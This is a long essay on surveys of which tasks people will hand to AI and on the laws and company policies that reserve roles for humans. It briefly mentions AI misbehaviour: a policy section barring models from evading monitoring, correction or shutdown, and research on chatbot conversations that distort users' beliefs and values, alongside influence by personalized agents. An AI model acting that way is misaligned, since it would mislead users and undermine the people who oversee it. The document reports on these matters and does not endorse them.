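People's general opinion of AI is a poor guide to which tasks they would hand over. The best repeated evidence on tasks comes from *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (Baumann, Urman and colleagues, 2025), which reports the results of a questionnaire run in Switzerland in early 2022 and again in the summer of 2023. About 1,500 people answered each time, and the researchers weighted both samples to match the population. Respondents chose the best way to make each of seven decisions: identifying fake news, setting an insurance premium, granting a loan, choosing whom to interview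 for a job, diagnosing a patient, ending a therapy and releasing a prisoner.

| Preferred arrangement, average of seven decisions | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Only a human decides | 18.0% | 25.5% |
| A human decides with AI advice | 42.1% | 40.6% |
| AI decides and a human checks | 30.0% | 26.1% |
| AI decides alone | 7.9% | 6.7% |

In 2023, two thirds of answers still favoured some form of sharing decisions between humans and AI, but opinion had shifted towards human control. About 40% of respondents wanted no AI at all in the most consequential decisions, such as releasing a prisoner or ending a therapy. People with university degrees kept fairly stable views, while those with less education became more critical.

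The researchers can't say what caused the change. By the second survey, 45% of respondents had tried ChatGPT, but Swiss news coverage of AI had also increased greatly, so people may have been reacting to what they read. The second survey also took place in the year concern jumped in the United States. If Swiss opinion followed the American pattern, most of the change may have happened by then.

In American healthcare, reluctance has held or grown. Pew Research Center's *60% of Americans Would Be Uncomfortable With Provider Relying on AI* (2023) reported the same percentage that Yam and colleagues found in June 2026. HealthDay's *Americans May Be Losing Trust for AI in Health Care* (2026) describes a poll for Ohio State University's medical centre in which the share of Americans open to AI as part of their care fell from 52% in 2024 to 42% in 2026. The share who thought AI could make healthcare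 more efficient also fell, from 64% to 55%.

Yet Americans have come to think better of AI's abilities. Between 2023 and 2026, the share telling Gallup that AI was worse than people fell by seven points for driving a car, six for financial advice and five for medical advice. Most of those who changed their answer now rate AI as about equal to people, not better. Openness to AI in medicine did not rise even slightly, which suggests that doubts about performance are not the main reason people refuse it. The evidence is weak, though, because the changes in ratings are small and Friis and Riley's respondents became more accepting only when they imagined an AI that clearly outperformed people.

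Opposition has also grown on a question where AI's performance hardly matters. In surveys by the Sentience Institute, which studies attitudes to digital minds, the share of Americans who said they would support a ban on developing sentient AI, meaning AI that can feel, rose from 58% in 2021 to 62% in 2023 and 66% in 2024 (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026, *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*). The question is about creating a kind of AI, not delegating a task, so the results are only indirect evidence about which tasks people refuse to hand over.

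In the same report, only 57% of the users surveyed on Prolific, a website where many researchers recruit participants, supported the ban. Of these users, 64% had talked with a robot or an AI, compared with 29% of the nationally representative sample. Experiments that recruit through Prolific may therefore understate the general public's opposition.

### Using AI without approving of it

The Next Web (2026) quotes Pew's Jeffrey Gottfried on Americans and AI: "They may use it, but they're still highly skeptical of it." People can hold both attitudes because they worry more about AI's effect on society than on themselves. In Gottfried and colleagues' survey, 40% expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years and 16% a positive one. For themselves, 31% expected a negative effect and 23% a positive one.

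Users in Rainie and Anderson's survey described their own experience even more favorably. 37% said AI had improved their self-confidence and 7% said it had worsened it. For social skills, the figures were 18% and 9%. But 69% of all adults surveyed thought AI would weaken bonds between people, and 64% thought it would undermine our sense of purpose by replacing us in most tasks.

Jobs are a large part of the worry. In Pew's June 2026 survey, 71% of Americans expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Among people under 30, the share rose from 61% to 73%. Gallup found that 41% of young adults had no trust at all in businesses to use AI responsibly, up from 29% a year earlier. A student can use a chatbot to improve her résumé and still fear that AI will take the job she is applying for.

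Young people's direct experience of AI is mixed too. A quarter of adults under 30 told Pew that chatbots help their creativity, and 20% said chatbots hurt it. Among people aged 65 and over, only 2% reported harm, but 77% did not use chatbots. A third of the under-30s don't use them either, and these non-users may account for some of the group's pessimism.

None of these worries is an objection to AI doing a particular task, so worsening opinion of AI doesn't show that people now keep more tasks for humans. Rising use doesn't show that they keep fewer, because much of the growth is in tasks that few people wanted to reserve. Between 2025 and 2026, the share of adults who told Quinnipiac they used AI rose from 37% to 51% for researching topics, from 17% to 27% for analysing data, and from 16% to 24% for creating images.

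### How many people confide in chatbots?

Emotional support is the best place to compare what people say with what they do, since many say they would refuse it from AI and anyone with a phone can get it. In Gottfried and colleagues' survey, people said whether they ever use chatbots for emotional support or advice, and for companionship:

| Age | Emotional support or advice | Companionship |
|---|---|---|
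| 18–29 | 20% | 7% |
| 30–49 | 13% | 6% |
| 50–64 | 4% | 2% |
| 65+ | 2% | 1% |

So roughly one adult in ten uses AI for emotional support. Quinnipiac found similar figures in March 2026, when 15% had used AI for personal advice and 5% for companionship. Higher figures from other surveys, such as the third of generative AI users that Gawel reported, come from broader questions or leave out people who don't use AI. Pew's 20% for under-30s rises to about 30% when only chatbot users are counted.

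These numbers are consistent with what people said earlier. In a Pew survey described by IT-Online, 79% of Americans said they would not want an AI chatbot if they were seeking mental health support. The remaining 21% is larger than the share who now use chatbots for emotional support. Some of the 79% have probably changed their minds or make an exception for small troubles, but use could have reached today's level even if none of them had.

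Company records seem to show much less emotional use. United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* describes a study of ChatGPT messages up to mid-2025, in which 1.9% concerned relationships and personal reflection and 0.4% concerned games or role-play. Anthropic, which makes Claude, studied about 4.5 million Claude conversations and found that 2.9% were what it calls affective, meaning that people sought things like coaching, counselling or companionship, according to the summary *Claude for Affective Use*.

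But a small share of messages can come from a large number of people. Silicon Canals' *By July 2025 ChatGPT had reached roughly 10% of the world's adults* gives 700 million weekly users and 18 billion messages a week, or about 26 messages per user. At 1.9%, about 340 million messages a week concern relationships and personal reflection. If everyone sends the same number of messages, then

share of all messages = share of users who confide × share of those users' messages that are personal

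Because the 1.9% is a share of messages, it doesn't show how many people confide in ChatGPT. If a tenth of users do, that is 70 million people, each sending about five personal messages a week, or 19% of their messages. If those who confide send 20 personal messages a week instead, there are only about 17 million of them, which is still a large number.

The share also depends on what counts as personal. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* puts 11% of usage in a category called "Expressing", which covers personal reflection, exploration and play. Anthropic (2026) looked for a different category, personal guidance, in a sample of a million Claude conversations from March and April 2026. About 6% qualified, and 12% of those concerned relationships, according to AI Productivity's *Anthropic Analyzed 1M Claude Chats*. Relationship guidance thus made up about 0.7% of all conversations. Most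 of the other guidance conversations concerned health, careers and money. The difference between 2.9% and 6% is not evidence of growth, because a question about changing jobs could count as guidance without being emotional.

Anthropic's 2025 study found that long coaching or counselling conversations sometimes turn into companionship, as Axios' *How Claude became an emotional support bot* (2025) reports. Someone in such a conversation may truthfully tell a pollster that they don't use AI for company.

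In healthcare, what people do seems further from what they say they want. The Becker's article *Comfort with AI in healthcare declines as use rises* reports that about 51% of adults had used AI to make an important health decision without consulting a professional. In what appears to be the same poll, 42% were open to AI in their care. Both figures can be true, because people stay in control when they consult a chatbot at home.

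### Refusing for an audience

Some people may refuse AI because of what others would think of them. Almog's experiment with remote workers is the clearest evidence because it varied only what an evaluator could see.

In July 2025, Almog hired the workers through the online labour market Upwork and paid them $10 each to sort 50 blurred images into 16 categories, such as bear, bicycle and oven. For each image, workers chose a category, saw the recommendation of an AI that was right 85% of the time, and could then switch to the AI's answer. A human resources specialist would score the workers, and 30% would get a second job at double the pay. The specialist saw only accuracy for one group, but for the others also saw how often each worker had switched to the AI's answer.

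Workers switched on 30.5% of all images when their AI use was private and 26.2% when it was visible, and their accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%. They knew that the specialist was supposed to care only about future accuracy on the same AI-assisted task, so they had no reason to hide their reliance on AI unless they expected a penalty for it.

Almog describes the choice with a simple model. Let *p* be how sure a worker is of their own answer and *κ* the chance that the AI is right. The best rule for accuracy is to switch when

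*p* ≤ *κ*

If the evaluator penalises reliance, the worker switches only when

*p* ≤ *κ* − *λ*

where *λ* is the penalty for relying on AI, measured in lost accuracy. With *κ* at 0.85 and *λ* at 0.10, a worker who is 80% sure keeps their own answer, although the AI's would be the better bet.

Workers were right to expect a penalty, at least from other workers. Almog rehired some of them to score other workers, with pay that depended on how accurate those workers turned out to be. On average, they marked someone down slightly more for three extra uses of the AI's answer than for one wrong answer, which implies a *λ* of about a third. A worker scored by evaluators like these would do best to ignore the AI whenever they were more than about half sure of their own answer.

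Almog told some workers that the specialist already knew about their strong record, but they avoided the AI just as much as the others. Workers seemed to fear looking as if they lacked confidence in their own judgement. When they could choose a quality for their public feedback to emphasise, 25.8% of those who expected the feedback to reveal how much they had relied on AI chose confidence in their judgement, compared with 11.9% of those whose AI use was private.

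If people hide using AI to sort pictures of bears, they may be even less willing to admit that they talk to a chatbot about a divorce. In Rainie and Anderson's survey, 39% of users at least sometimes felt that using a chatbot was cheating. Almog also cites Ling, Kale and Imas, who found that people under-report their AI use in a university survey to make a good impression. Surveys may therefore overstate refusal and understate emotional use.

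But being watched can't explain most refusals. It reduced reliance on the AI by only about 14%, and the task was image sorting, which is routine work. Wenger and colleagues' participants leaned towards comfort from a human even when they were choosing alone at a screen.

### Lending, life insurance and kidneys

People have often used a service that their society condemned. The medieval Church forbade lending at interest, but merchants hid the interest in other contracts, such as currency exchanges. Theologians gradually allowed lenders compensation for risk and loss, and sixteenth-century England legalised interest up to 10%. "Usury" gradually came to mean charging too much interest. Many Muslims still consider any interest forbidden, and Islamic banks use other contracts.

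Life insurance took a similar path. France banned it in the seventeenth century, and critics saw it as a bet on someone's death. Britain's Life Assurance Act of 1774 required buyers to have a stake in the insured person's survival, which separated protecting a family from gambling on strangers. According to the sociologist Viviana Zelizer, many Americans found life insurance offensive in the early nineteenth century but later came to see it as a responsible father's duty.

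The sale of organs has not become acceptable in the same way. Nearly every country bans it, even though many patients die waiting for a transplant. Iran, which regulates payments for kidneys, is the best-known exception. People object to the payment, mainly because poor people would sell, richer people would buy, and the seller could not get the kidney back. They accept transplants without payment, including kidney exchange, which Roth helped to develop and which lets patients swap willing donors who don't match them.

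Lending and life insurance became respectable partly because lawmakers could permit one version while forbidding the one critics feared most. Ordinary families also wanted these services. Organs can be donated or exchanged without payment, so lawmakers can allow transplants and keep the ban on selling them. The ban also prevents most people from seeing a regulated market, which might confirm their fears or ease them.

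Confiding in a chatbot looks more like borrowing money, because people can do it in private without anyone else's agreement, and many already do it while others disapprove. An AI judge is closer to the sale of organs, because a defendant can't choose the judge, may suffer irreversible harm, and will often be poor. Letting AI advise while a human decides could be the permitted alternative, as kidney exchange is to organ sales, and the ban on AI judges might then last.

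The comparison is limited because these three cases are a small selection made with hindsight. The two changes took generations, while people have had chatbots for only four years. Lending money is also much the same act as it was in 1300, but AI keeps changing, so people may be judging something different in each poll. A personal preference for human comfort is not repugnance in Roth's sense, so it could last without any ban.

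People can also come to reject a practice they once accepted, as they did with slavery. Wide use of AI today does not guarantee approval later, and concern has grown most since 2021 in the age group that uses chatbots most.

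## Which rules already reserve a place for humans?

Lawmakers and AI companies have turned some of the public's refusals into rules. Some rules bar AI from a role, such as therapist. Others let AI help but require a human to make or review the decision. A few give people the right to reach a human on request. None of these rules covers AI advice about faith, the role Americans rejected most in Kennedy and colleagues' survey.

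### What people ask for

More than 73% of Americans want a legal right to deal with a real person in medicine, court, schools and benefits offices, according to a Johns Hopkins University survey of 2,122 adults described in The Independent's *Hate talking to AI customer support?* (2026). WDBO's *Hate AI support?* reports that the demand was consistent across party lines and among people who view AI positively. Respondents also wanted the law to limit what AI does in schools, courts, government and essential services, and in treating physical and mental illness.

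People who like AI also support a right to a human, which suggests that the demand isn't simply hostility to the technology. Someone can be glad to rebook an appointment with a chatbot and still want a person when the chatbot gets it wrong. But survey respondents can support this right without giving anything up, and support might fall if it meant higher fees or a longer queue.

Most daily AI users want human control too. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports that 72% of adults had used a major AI tool, up from 50% in November 2024, and 27% used AI every day. Fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision on hiring, loans, college admission or parole without human supervision. Even if all of them were daily users, more than six in ten daily users would still not let AI decide alone.

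Patients often have no chance to refuse. Pew Research Center's *Many Americans don’t think they have a say whether AI is used* reports that many Americans feel they have little or no influence over AI in their healthcare and would like more.

### Roles closed to AI

Illinois has one of the strictest laws. Since August 2025, only a licensed professional may provide therapy there, and nobody may advertise or sell therapy by AI. Licensed therapists may use AI for scheduling, billing and notes, but they may not let it hold therapeutic conversations with clients or detect their emotions. Therapists must review and approve any treatment plan that AI drafts. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000.

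The law has no exception for clients who would prefer an AI therapist, so it fits Roth's idea of repugnance, in which outsiders stop a transaction between willing parties. The state's professional regulator gave more practical reasons, which were to protect patients from unqualified products and to protect the jobs of human therapists. Better AI could ease concerns about quality, but it would increase concerns about jobs.

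The law exempts peer support, religious counselling, and self-help material that doesn't claim to be therapy. An app sold in Chicago as an "AI therapist" is illegal, but a general chatbot that comforts someone through a divorce is probably legal as long as nobody presents it as treatment. The law defines therapy broadly enough that this could be disputed.

Nevada passed a similar law in June 2025. Companies there may not offer AI programmed to do what would count as professional mental health care if a person did it. The state also barred public schools from using AI to do the mental health work of counsellors and psychologists. Friis and Riley list school psychologists among the jobs that AI could do but people don't want it to do, so the law matches public opinion here. Utah passed a law the same year that allows mental health chatbots, but their makers must disclose that users are talking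 to AI and must follow limits on advertising and on selling users' health data.

Some states reserve professional titles for humans more than the tasks themselves. Oregon doesn't let an AI agent call itself a nurse, and California forbids AI products from suggesting that a licensed clinician is giving the advice. These rules prevent deception but don't stop a chatbot from explaining a rash. Illinois goes further by barring community colleges from using AI as a course's only source of instruction, though a human teacher may use it as much as they like.

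### Decisions that need a human

The best-known rule of this kind is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, which took effect in 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. Article 22 applies, for example, when a bank's software rejects an online loan application and no employee looks at it.

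Article 22 of the GDPR lets a company fully automate a significant decision about a person if a contract with the person requires it, national or EU law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to widen the contract exception by making clear that it can apply even where a human could have made the decision. Article 22 also does not restrict AI that only advises, so an employer can let AI rank 500 applicants as long as a person makes a real choice among them.

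The main difficulty has been deciding what counts as a real choice. European regulators say that a token review isn't enough and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the result. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice extended the rule in a case about a woman who was refused a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave the lender a low score. The court held that producing the score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it, so a company can't always avoid Article 22 by having someone else make the final decision.

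Britain has loosened its version through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Organisations may automate most decisions that significantly affect people if they inform those people and let them contest the result and ask for a human to intervene. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. In other cases, people are in effect no longer protected by a general restriction and have to ask for human involvement themselves.

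California has a narrower rule covering one of the healthcare tasks Americans most want to keep from AI. Since January 2025, the state has barred algorithms from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. A doctor or another qualified health professional must make that decision. Software can still approve a claim, which is sensible if people's fear is a wrongful refusal.

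AI companies impose similar conditions on their customers. OpenAI's usage policies, revised in October 2025, forbid automating high-stakes decisions without human review in areas such as employment, credit, insurance, law and medicine. Anthropic requires a qualified professional to check Claude's output in several such fields before it reaches consumers. These conditions apply by contract, so they don't bind a lender that runs its own model, and an applicant who suspects a breach may have no way to prove it.

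### A human on request

When a company relies on the contract or consent exception, the GDPR also lets the person demand human intervention, explain their side and contest the decision. This is close to the right that most of the Johns Hopkins respondents wanted.

A newer EU directive covers conversations as well as decisions. Since June 2026, member states have had to ensure that consumers who use a chatbot when buying financial services online can ask to talk to a person. The United States has no general federal right of this kind.

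A right to ask for a human suits mixed preferences better than a ban, since people who like the chatbot can keep it. But people have to know that a machine is involved and be willing to complain, and those appealing against a refused benefit may have the least time and energy to do so.

### Companion chatbots

State rules on companion chatbots reserve hardly anything for humans. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires companion services to have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services. The services must also remind users, at the start of use and at least every three hours in long sessions, that they aren't talking to a human.

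California's law took effect in January 2026. Operators must disclose that the chatbot is AI whenever a reasonable person could mistake it for a human, and they must have a protocol for suicide and self-harm. For users they know are minors, they must also suggest a break every three hours and take measures against sexually explicit images. Users harmed by a violation can sue. The law excludes customer service bots and many video game characters.

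Neither state forbids companies to sell friendship or romance to adults. The crisis referral sends people to a human when their lives may be at risk, but otherwise the rules mostly ensure that users know they are talking to an AI, which most already know. Wenger and colleagues' participants chose comfort from AI about four times in ten even when it was labeled as AI, so a reminder every three hours probably won't change many choices.

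### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how its models should behave. A section added in October 2025, "Respect real-world ties", has the document's highest level of authority, so neither developers nor users can switch it off. It forbids any relationship that "undermines the user's capacity or desire for meaningful human interactions" (OpenAI, 2025). The model may not flirt unprompted or escalate emotional closeness. If a user is lonely, it can offer to talk, but it shouldn't say it wishes it could hold them.

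The model can therefore still act as a confidant, within limits set by OpenAI. The same version has similar rules on mental health. The model should be supportive and mention other help when appropriate, but it must not diagnose, recommend specific treatments or end the conversation.

OpenAI has tried to measure whether its models comply. It defines emotional reliance as signs of unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT that could replace real-world support or interfere with daily life, Search Engine Journal reports. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company worked with more than 170 mental health experts on an update that cut responses falling short of its standards in sensitive conversations by 65–80%. OpenAI ran these tests itself, and they assess single responses. A model could pass them all and still have the effect Shi and colleagues found with an earlier model,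 when a month of ordinary personal conversations reduced the share of people who would take their problems to a human.

In *Our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026), OpenAI commits not to optimise for time spent on its products that doesn't benefit users. This promise is harder for outsiders to check than a chatbot's replies, because it concerns how the company trains and runs its models.

On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values, including human agency and care (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, and care includes following relevant social and professional norms (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). A new section on human oversight bars the model from evading monitoring, correction or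 shutdown (KIberblick, *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, 2026). OpenAI concedes that its models do not yet fully behave as the document describes.

The revised Model Spec is clearest that the user decides. If a user is about to send an angry e-mail that they would later regret, the model can point this out, but it should not treat its guess about what the user will eventually want as a decision the user has already made. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, summarises the position as warning people and then letting them make their own mistakes. Mowshowitz found the two versions similar in philosophy and practice, though the new one drops passages on kindness and loving humanity.

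For moral questions, the 2025 version distinguished contested issues from settled ones. The model should normally explain the laws, norms and cultural views on whether euthanasia should be legal without taking a stance, but it should say clearly that slavery is wrong if asked whether slavery should be legal. According to Newsroom America, the 2026 version keeps objectivity as a strong default, and users can still ask for a particular perspective. OpenAI explained its restraint in March by saying that a model acting on its own view of the social good would leave the company "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

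Anthropic reaches similar results with few fixed rules. Its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, describes the character and values the company wants the model to have. Claude may give emotional support while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support. Anthropic judges reliance on Claude by whether the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who wants a piece of code but doesn't want to learn programming can rely on Claude for it, but relying on Claude for all one's company might fail this test. On divisive questions such as abortion, Claude keeps its personal opinions to itself by default.

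Businesses can nevertheless have Claude play a companion, within limits of honesty, and users can ask it to stop suggesting professional help if there are no signs of danger. Neither company reserves emotional support for humans, though both try to keep other people in the user's life. Their position is far from that of the Americans who rated replacing therapists with AI as repugnant, and closer to that of the roughly one in ten adults who already confide in a chatbot.

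### Where the rules and the refusals differ

The table compares some of the public's refusals with the rules that apply in the United States.

| Role or task | Public opinion | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Therapist | among the jobs most repugnant to automate | AI therapy banned in Illinois and Nevada, regulated in Utah |
| Deciding insurance claims | 46% want no AI | a clinician must make medical denials in California |
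| Companion | more expect harm than help for lonely people | disclosure and crisis protocols in New York and California |
| Advice about faith | 73% want no AI | no specific limit |
| Judging whether two people could fall in love | about two thirds want no AI | no specific limit |

The strictest rules cover work that states already license. Illinois was able to ban AI therapy by adding to the duties of the regulator that already licensed therapists. Matchmakers and spiritual advisers need no licence, so they have no regulator to enforce a ban. They also rarely make decisions that someone could appeal, so rules modelled on Article 22 of the GDPR don't cover them either.

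Religion has further protection from regulation in the United States. The Supreme Court held unanimously in 2012 that the government may not interfere in a religious group's choice of its ministers, so a law against robot preachers would face a serious constitutional challenge. Company policy does not reserve preaching for humans either. Where OpenAI mentions religion in its 2025 rules on objectivity, it asks the model to describe less familiar traditions with proper context and respect.

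Religious bodies can decide for themselves which roles to reserve for humans, and some did so long before AI. Under Catholic canon law, only a priest can hear a confession, however wise or discreet the alternative. Kodaiji, a Buddhist temple in Kyoto, chose instead to let a robot, Mindar, preach. A worshipper who objects can go to another temple, but no authority handles complaints about chatbots that give believers spiritual advice at home.

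Some older rules reserve jobs for humans without mentioning AI. American states set a minimum ratio of adults to children in day-care centres, so a centre can't replace its staff with machines. Most states also require an authorised officiant at a wedding. These rules are easy to overlook because nobody has yet had much reason to challenge them. A company that wanted to sell robot childcare would have to ask for a change in the law, which would open parents' private preferences to public debate.

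## How should developers treat these preferences?

A company that makes an AI assistant has to decide how it should respond when asked to do a task that many people want to keep for humans. Laws and company policies settle this for only a few tasks, such as therapy and insurance denials. Developers could defer to the public's refusals, try to overcome them with better systems and explanations, offer the service and let each person choose, or let the public decide collectively.

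### Defer: refusals set the limit

The main premise of deference is that people may refuse something that would happen to them without having to justify it, as a patient may refuse an operation that would probably help. Supporters can add that the refusals are few and fairly steady. Friis and Riley's respondents firmly protected only about 12% of occupations, and repeated surveys have not found that refusals fade as use spreads. Supporters can also argue that holding back is the easier mistake to undo. A company can enter counselling a year later, but a town that has closed its counselling service may not find the staff to reopen it. If these arguments are right, developers should keep their products out of the roles that most people reserve for humans, even where the products would do well.

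A patient's right to refuse covers only their own operation. Most people would not confide in a chatbot, but that gives them no right to decide for the one adult in ten who does, and who may have nobody else to talk to. Some refusals also rest on poor information. In Bigman and Gray's surgery scenario, most participants chose the machine once they could see that it succeeded much more often than the doctor.

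Supporters of deference can reply that the public's refusals should determine only what an assistant does without being asked. Wheeler and colleagues open their paper with an invented character, Maya, who approves a reply to her landlord and a cheaper flight. She hesitates when her AI agent offers to expand the notes in her therapy journal, adjust her blood pressure medication and negotiate her pay. Under this version of deference, the agent would not make those offers, but it could help if Maya asked.

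In private matters, this concession leaves little difference between deferring to the public and letting each person choose. The case for deference still holds for people who don't get to choose, such as a defendant facing an AI judge or a toddler in a nursery staffed by robots.

### Do refusals that ignore consequences count for less?

One reason to give less weight to refusals that don't depend on consequences is that evidence can't correct them if they are mistaken. Another is that people's stated reasons may not be their real ones. According to Marginal Revolution's post on the moralization research, when someone's reasons for opposing AI collapse one after another, "you’re probably not watching someone think." And if one general attitude drives opposition to both AI art and AI legal work, a person's objection to AI lawyers may have little to do with the law.

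In an August 2026 essay, Oldemburgo de Mello asks whether an absolute objection to AI is reasonable. One reply is that most people hold some absolute convictions. Someone who opposes slavery would not reconsider on learning that it raised output, and nobody thinks less of the view for that. So ignoring consequences can't by itself count against a conviction. The weight of a conviction depends on whether the principle is sound and whether it applies to AI, and measuring how firmly people hold it can't settle either question.

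Some absolute objections still depend on facts. An illustrator who calls AI art theft is making a claim about how companies trained their models, and might accept a model trained only on licensed pictures. But a company couldn't satisfy a believer who thinks a confessor must be a fellow sinner by changing how it trains its model. Developers can learn more by asking which facts an objection depends on than by asking whether better results would change it.

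It also matters whether people are refusing AI for themselves or for others. People don't have to justify keeping AI out of their own lives, and developers can easily respect that choice. People who want to stop others from using AI need reasons that those others can assess. For example, "My view would not change whatever the results" is a poor reason to give a lonely man who says a chatbot helps him.

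Developers are badly placed to judge which convictions deserve less weight, because they profit from discounting them. Introducing the August essay, the psychologist Michael Inzlicht stresses that the people who moralize AI are a minority, even if a loud one. Their numbers are relevant to whether they should get a ban, but not to whether they may opt out. In *AI's Fiercest Critics Are Opting Out of the Conversations That Matters Most*, Oldemburgo de Mello (2026) holds the critics partly responsible for their absence from those conversations. But critics may have less reason to stay if companies with far more money and influence treat every moral objection as a customer's worry to be soothed.

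### Improve and persuade

On another view, developers should treat most refusals as doubts about performance. People who turn down a better service end up worse off, sometimes much worse off, and accurate information can remove their doubts. Developers should therefore build better systems and describe them so that people see their value. The best evidence for this view is that Friis and Riley's respondents accepted automation in far more occupations when they imagined a better and cheaper AI.

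Emotional support is the hardest case for this view, because people still lean towards humans even though AI's written comfort already scores higher than strangers'. In medicine, Americans rate AI's abilities somewhat higher than they did in 2023 but are no more open to it. Companies are also poor judges of which refusals are misunderstandings, since every refusal they overcome may bring a new customer. Supporters can answer these objections by limiting persuasion to performance claims that users can check, and by having companies accept refusals made for other reasons.

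A company can choose how to describe a task. Castelo and colleagues' dating advertisement, for example, called data the best basis for choosing a date but gave readers no evidence for that claim. A hospital that shows a patient a trial in which software found more tumours than radiologists did, by contrast, gives the patient evidence about their own worry.

*Responsible Personalisation* (2026), a paper on robots that adapt to their users, suggests that a robot may influence people if it does so openly and in pursuit of what they themselves want, and if they know enough to turn it down. It describes manipulation as replacing what users would want on reflection with the goals of the system or its designer. The dating advertisement left people free to ignore it, but it served them only if data actually predicts good matches. By the same standard, a clinic could fairly tell a nervous patient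 that reading a scan is largely pattern recognition, because that is true and relevant to the choice.

Transparency may protect people less than one would hope. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), participants ranked options with help from a conversational agent. The agent was more influential when it drew on the participant's personal context, even though this added no new evidence. Participants clearly noticed the personalization, but their rankings still moved towards the AI's. They did not find the agent more trustworthy, competent or correct, so a survey about trust would have missed the effect. The paper recommends measuring influence directly, for instance by how far people move from their initial judgment. A developer that reframes a task could do the same by recording what people wanted before they read the new description. But *Responsible Personalisation* points out that someone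 would still have to judge whether the influence served the user's goals.

### Offer, and let each person choose

People disagree so much about what to delegate that no single rule will suit everyone. They usually know their own circumstances better than a company does, and whom they confide in seems to be their own business. If this is right, developers should offer the service, describe it honestly and let each person decide.

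The experiments by Shi and colleagues support asking people for their preference first, since AI support stood out only for those who had chosen it. People who aren't asked seem to miss a benefit rather than suffer harm, at least in a five-minute chat. Even people who asked for a human and got one received less support than they had expected, by 0.69 points on a seven-point scale.

Asking may also affect what people want. *Constructive Alignment* (2026), a paper on governing how preferences change when people use AI, cites a line of research that began in 1956, when the psychologist Jack Brehm reported that people liked an item more after choosing it. It also cites later critics who argue that such experiments partly reveal preferences people already had.

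A more serious objection is path dependence. If trying AI support leads people to choose it again, their later satisfaction is weak evidence that the change was good for them. In the chapter *Sour grapes* (2016, first published in 1983), Elster illustrates a similar problem with a fable. A hungry fox can't reach some grapes, so he decides they are sour and stops wanting them. If welfare consists of getting what one wants, the fox loses nothing by going without. But he thinks the grapes are sour only because he can't have them, so his opinion can't justify keeping them from him. Elster calls such preferences adaptive.

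The preface to the 2016 edition of Elster's *Sour Grapes* argues that if people's preferences adapted without limit, whatever anyone did would satisfy them, so we could not use satisfaction to decide what to do. In the fable, the fox would still have been better off with the grapes, even after he decided they were sour.

A widow whose friends rarely answer the phone may decide that friends are tiring and a chatbot is better company. Her contentment would be weak evidence about whether she would be happier with friends who answered. Unlike Aesop's fox, who gave up on grapes he couldn't reach, she came to want more of something that a company gave her. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) describes this as an AI system helping to produce the preferences it then satisfies, and argues that satisfying such a preference isn't the same as helping a person flourish.

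Ratings from real users add to the doubt. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) analysed users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of conversations with Claude, including conversations that could disempower users by distorting their picture of reality, their value judgments or their actions. Users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for this more favourably than the baseline. Ratings were well below the baseline where a user's values or actions did seem to have been distorted, but above it where users seemed to have adopted a distorted picture of reality, perhaps because people who believe something false don't know it. Each rating covered a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated different replies.

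Defenders of individual choice can reply that people adapt all the time, often for the better. A failed pianist may come to love singing in a choir. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and Adaptive Preferences*, argues that the problem is covert influence, where the person is necessarily unaware of what explains the preference. Deliberately shaping one's own character, by contrast, can make a person more autonomous. Bruckner (2011), in *Colburn on Covert Influences*, answers that Colburn has not shown anything wrong with preferences formed through covert influence. If Bruckner is right, critics of AI companionship need to point to some harm, not just a hidden cause.

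According to Ingrid Robeyns's LibreTexts chapter *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, the philosopher Serene Khader counts a preference as adaptive if it conflicts with a person's basic flourishing, formed in conditions that were bad for flourishing, and would not have formed in good ones. A widow who talks to a chatbot on some evenings and sees her sister on Sundays doesn't have an adaptive preference by this definition. She might if she had stopped seeing anyone.

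Robeyns also repeats Khader's warnings against finding adaptive preferences where there are none. One mistake is to treat a practical constraint as a state of mind. A man facing an eight-month wait for a therapist may say he prefers the chatbot because it is the best option he has. He needs a shorter waiting list, and his preferences don't need correcting.

There is also no untouched preference to restore, since talking to a person changed what Shi and colleagues' participants chose next, too. Defenders of choice can therefore concentrate on letting people switch to AI and back. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* lists the requirements as meaningful options, an understanding of the consequences, the ability to refuse or leave and to revise one's aims, and a part in governing the systems that shape one's choices. An app that asks users what they prefer only once, at sign-up, provides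 very little of this.

### Decide publicly

Letting each person choose is not enough if one person's choice changes what is left for others. Suppose a bereavement helpline's night shift takes 1,000 calls a month and costs $3,000, or $3 a call. If 700 callers switch to a chatbot, each remaining call costs $10, and the charity may close the line. The other 300 callers would then lose a service they preferred, although nobody set out to take it from them. Some people therefore argue that voters, legislators or public services should decide which human services to keep, because individuals choosing separately can't.

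In *Replaceable but Employed* (2026), the economist Joshua Gans models a less visible harm to workers. In his model, workers value both producing something useful and the difference their own performance makes. A machine that could do the job leaves their work just as useful but reduces their sense of making a difference, even if nobody ever uses the machine.

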